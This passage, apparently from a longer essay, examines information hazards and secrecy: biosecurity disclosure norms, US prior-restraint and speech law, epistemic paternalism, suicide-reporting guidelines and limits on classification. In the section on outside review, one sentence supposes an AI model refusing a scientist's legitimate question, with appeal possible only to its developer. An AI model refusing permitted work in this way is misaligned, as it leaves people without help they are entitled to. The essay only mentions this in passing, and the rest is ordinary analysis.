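Secrecy can also leave defenders uninformed. In August 2001 the FBI arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, an al-Qaeda member who had been learning to fly airliners. The 9/11 Commission thought that publicity about his arrest might have disrupted the plot, and one of the plotters told interrogators that its organiser would have called off the attacks if he had known about the arrest. Statements from a prisoner under interrogation aren't very reliable, and the silence about Moussaoui had as much to do with ordinary police practice as with classification. Still, the case suggests that the public and other agencies may be able to use a fact that the agency holding it doesn't know how to use. In 2018, according to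 FCW, government overseers were complaining that old policies kept security agencies from sharing critical information.

### Talking about threats without spreading them

The secrecy orders on patents reduced later invention, and researchers can roughly estimate the reduction from citations. Silence's effect on pandemic research is harder to measure, because there is no way to count the conversations that didn't happen.

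Part of the biosecurity field belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members follow strict informal norms about information hazards. *Bioinfohazards*, a post by Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, describes how people warn newcomers off the subject but can't explain why, because the reasons might be hazardous too. The post also lists harms that such silence can cause. Researchers may not develop a vaccine against something they haven't heard of, and laboratories may repeat a dangerous experiment because nobody published the danger.

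Informal talk has stopped risky work before. In the early 1970s a graduate student mentioned that her laboratory planned to combine genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals with bacterial DNA. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, heard about the plan and pointed out to her supervisor that the bacteria involved live in the human gut. According to Crawford and colleagues, the laboratory had not fully thought this through. A rule against discussing dangerous ideas with outsiders might have prevented that warning.

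The blog post *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack* (EA stands for effective altruism) makes a sharper criticism from inside the field. It argues that senior people disagree about what is hazardous and have too little time to explain their judgments, so junior people defer to them and keep to a few approved projects, such as protective equipment and germ-killing ultraviolet light. Withholding details also makes the field's requests hard to justify to outsiders. Powered respirators for 1% of the world's population would cost about $40 billion at $500 each and last about five years. No finance ministry will spend that without asking what kind of pandemic would require them, and advocates who refuse to answer will look as if they have no answer.

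In *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024) argue for more caution. They cite al-Qaeda's claim that it became interested in biological weapons because of its enemies' warnings, and worry that well-meaning discussion groups could produce most of the new ideas for catastrophic attacks. They also argue that the details of such attacks seldom change what defenders should do, because cleaner indoor air and faster vaccine development would help against many different pathogens. This answers the point about vaccines well, but a ministry can't use it to decide how many respirators to buy.

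Bakerlee and Alexanian illustrate the danger with a hypothetical weapon design that accounts for 5% of the risk of a biological catastrophe over 30 years. Other people would discover it in ten years anyway, which leaves 20 years of exposure. If someone publishes it now, the exposure becomes 30 years, so the risk from this design rises by half. The total risk would therefore rise by 2.5% of its previous level, not by 2.5 percentage points as Bakerlee and Alexanian conclude. If the chance of a catastrophe had been 4%, it would become 4.1%. An extra chance of one in a thousand is still a lot when the event could kill many millions of people, but it is much smaller than their figure, and defenders who used the extra ten years well could cancel it.

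Their point about lone decisions is harder to answer. If 24 people discover something dangerous and keep quiet, the 25th can still release it permanently. Suppose each of the 25 has a 4% chance of publishing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one will publish is then 64%. Bakerlee and Alexanian conclude that people should consult others before they publish. The same arithmetic is also a reason to doubt that silence will last long, and so to prepare defences early.

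The two sides disagree less than it may sound. Alexanian gave feedback on the critical post, which asks for a written manual, a person newcomers can ask and a closed forum for discussion. The guidance she and Bakerlee wrote provides much of the first two, and lists subjects they consider safe to discuss, including one of the H5N1 papers. A grant-maker who replied to the post added that much of the field's secrecy is unrelated to hazards and comes from a lack of time to write things up and a wish not to upset donors, both of which are easier to fix.

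### What American law allows

American courts are far more reluctant to let a government stop a publication in advance (a prior restraint) than to let it punish the publisher afterwards. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court threw out an order that had shut down a scandal sheet, but it allowed for rare exceptions, such as blocking publication of the sailing dates of troop ships in wartime. In 1971 it ruled six to three that newspapers could print the Pentagon Papers, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a restraint. The *Progressive* case ended before a higher court decided whether the exceptions extend to weapon designs.

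Courts have good reasons to be reluctant to block publication in advance. A judge who does so has to predict harm that hasn't happened, usually on the word of officials who want the material hidden, and the public never finds out whether the prediction was right. The objection is that punishment afterwards is no use if one publication could enable someone to kill a million people. This is persuasive for a very small number of publications, and the troop-ship exception suggests that courts would accept it for some of them.

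The law also limits punishment after publication. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a speaker may advocate crime unless the speech is intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. This rule is hard to apply to instructions, because a manual may advocate nothing and the crime may come years later. The best-known test case involved *Hit Man*, a handbook for contract killers that a man followed when he murdered three people in Maryland in 1993. The victims' relatives sued the publisher, Paladin, which conceded for the purposes of the case that it had intended to help criminals. In 1997 an appeals court ruled that the First Amendment did not bar the lawsuit. Paladin later settled and stopped selling the book, but the text was soon on the internet.

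Few publishers would make such a concession, so the ruling is less useful than it looks for removing dangerous manuals. The 1999 law on bomb-making instructions has the same weakness. The law professor Eugene Volokh, in *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), doubts that intent is a workable test. The same page can help a chemist, a novelist and a poisoner, and its author may not care which of them reads it. Volokh would generally protect publication to the public, with exceptions for material that has almost no lawful use and for extraordinarily serious dangers such as nuclear or biological attack.

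The First Amendment restrains only the government, so a journal may refuse a paper, a website may delete a page and an AI developer may leave material out of its training data without raising a constitutional question. Government employees can also sign away part of their freedom to publish. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made a former CIA officer hand over his earnings from a book he had not submitted for review, although the government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained nothing classified.

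### Controlling information for people's own good

Philosophers call some of these restrictions epistemic paternalism, which means controlling what people learn, without consulting them, for their own good. Alvin Goldman introduced the term in a 1991 article, which focused on one such good, having true beliefs.

Goldman pointed out that even if people should base their conclusions on all the evidence available to them, it doesn't follow that others should give them all the evidence. Judges, for example, often keep a defendant's earlier crimes from the jury. The crimes are relevant, but jurors may give them too much weight, and a jury that knows less may reach the right verdict more often. Schools similarly don't teach every theory anyone has held. Goldman thought such control is sometimes justified, depending on how well the controller knows the subject, how the audience is likely to reason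 and what other sources the audience has.

The usual objection to restricting information is that it treats adults as unable to think for themselves. Courts also withhold evidence from jurors, but they do so under public rules, and lawyers for both sides argue over what to exclude. Newspaper readers have no such representatives. The people who decide what to withhold also have biases, which an audience can't detect if it never sees the missing evidence. The philosopher Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij has answered that people are too overconfident to correct their own errors reliably, so leaving them alone doesn't serve them well. He may be right, but his argument also applies to the people who decide what to withhold.

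The philosopher Emma Bullock argued in 2018 that epistemic paternalism faces a dilemma. If true beliefs matter because they make people's lives go better, epistemic paternalism is just ordinary paternalism and needs the same justification. If they matter for their own sake, it is hard to see why that entitles anyone to interfere.

Advice to leave suicide methods out of the news fits the first half of her dilemma, because it is meant to keep readers alive and a description of a method may be accurate. The justification has to be that some readers are in a crisis that will pass and would later be glad not to have read the description. That is a strong reason, though nearly all the other readers also lose the detail. They lose little, because hardly anyone needs it.

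Secrecy about weapons, by contrast, isn't paternalistic, because a government that hides the design of a bomb is protecting the people a reader might kill, not the reader. Someone who rejects all paternalism can still accept this secrecy if it works.

### Journalists and suicide guidelines

Journalists have objected to suicide guidelines because they distrust the evidence that coverage leads to imitation and dislike outsiders telling them what to print. *Mindset*, written by Canadian journalists in 2014, told colleagues not to "shy away from writing about suicide", but it agreed with the health experts on some points, including leaving out details of methods.

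Sinyor and colleagues found that detailed and sensational reporting increased in the months after *Mindset* appeared, but so did the number of articles that mentioned warning signs and alternatives to suicide. Robin Williams died during those months, so it is hard to say how much of these changes was due to the journalists' advice.

Simon Tatz, a former public health director of the Australian Medical Association, criticizes Australia's suicide-reporting guidelines in Pearls and Irritations, an opinion site. He argues that they preserve a taboo. By his account, news outlets report a famous person's "sudden death" and print a helpline number without saying what happened, while they describe murders and massacres in full with no helpline. He adds that nobody has evaluated the guidelines, and that 3,214 Australians died by suicide in 2023, up from 3,166 in 2021.

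The numbers give his argument little support. The increase is 1.5%, but Australia's population grew faster, so the rate fell slightly. A national total also can't show what would have happened without the guidelines. He is closer to the truth about evaluation. Researchers have found improvements in how Australian media report suicide, but the estimate of 139 lives saved comes from a model that assumes the guidelines work. His comparison with murder might also support more restraint rather than less. Some campaigners already ask the media not to publicise the names of mass killers, in case others imitate them.

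Defenders of media guidelines reply that the guidelines shape how journalists report suicide but do not forbid them to report it. Coverage in Toronto supports this. After the campaign there, Sinyor and colleagues counted 3,065 articles with a major focus on suicide in the city's main news outlets in 2020 and 2021, or about four a day, so the subject was hardly taboo. But the reply isn't true everywhere. Newspapers in Vienna agreed not to report subway suicides at all, and in Guyana the number of reports fell after a law restricted them.

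Some stories depend on details that would normally be left out. A reporter investigating repeated deaths in a prison may have to say something about how the prisoners died to show that the authorities ignored a known danger. A guideline lets an editor decide that this is worth the risk, but a criminal ban leaves the decision to a prosecutor who works for the same government that runs the prison.

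### Limits on what anyone may restrict

Most critics of secrecy want to limit it rather than abolish it. Narrowing the scope of a restriction is the limit that conflicts least with its purpose, because officials can guard information more carefully if they hide only what an attacker can't find elsewhere. The Moynihan Commission wanted Congress to write such limits into law and to make officials weigh the public benefit of disclosure before classifying anything, but Congress did not pass the law.

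The United States could also reduce the number of officials who can create secrets. In 2024, 1,661 had the authority to make original classification decisions, and the Information Security Oversight Office thinks many of them don't need it. At one agency, four officials had this authority and none had used it in nearly 15 years.

Expiry dates help keep secrets from piling up. The Moynihan Commission proposed that secrecy end after ten years unless an agency certified that the information still needed protection, and after 30 years unless disclosure would do demonstrable harm. This suits diplomatic cables and war plans, which become less sensitive with age. Technical information may become more sensitive. Crawford and colleagues give the example of the smallpox genome, which was of little use to an attacker when scientists published it but became more dangerous as making DNA got cheaper. For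 such information, compulsory review after a set period makes more sense than automatic release.

In 2024 the American government had the equivalent of 1,384 full-time staff working mainly on declassification, including 539 who dealt with freedom of information requests. To review the 55 million copied decisions from 2016 alone, each of the 1,384 would have to read about 40,000 documents. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *PIDB Submits 2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) lists AI-assisted declassification as one of the board's main concerns. A machine could find duplicates and documents that quote material already released. Letting it decide alone would be risky, since a wrong release can't be undone.

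Outside review addresses the question of who decides. Reviewers can also correct themselves, as the advisory board did over the H5N1 papers. Decisions to classify documents can be appealed to a formal panel, though its members are officials from the agencies that keep the secrets. Private restrictions often offer less opportunity for appeal. If an AI model refuses to answer a scientist's legitimate question, the scientist can usually appeal only to the company that trained it.

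Formal procedures may matter less than the person in charge. Between 1993 and 1997 the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, released a complete list of American nuclear tests, the size of the stocks of bomb material and much other information. One newspaper columnist compared her first announcement to the attack on Pearl Harbor, but no comparable disaster followed. Aftergood, who saw the programme up close, concludes in his article for the Federation of American Scientists that a committed leader achieves more than a well-drafted policy. But her successors returned to the old habits, which is an argument for having the policy as well.

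Managed access is an old attempt to avoid choosing between publishing information and hiding it. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill opposed requiring a medical certificate for every purchase of poison, because that would make poisons expensive and sometimes impossible to get for legitimate uses. He preferred a register in which the seller recorded the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. Honest buyers could then get what they needed, and the police would have a record if someone lied. A register would work less well for documents because, unlike poisons, they are not used up and readers can copy them for everyone else.
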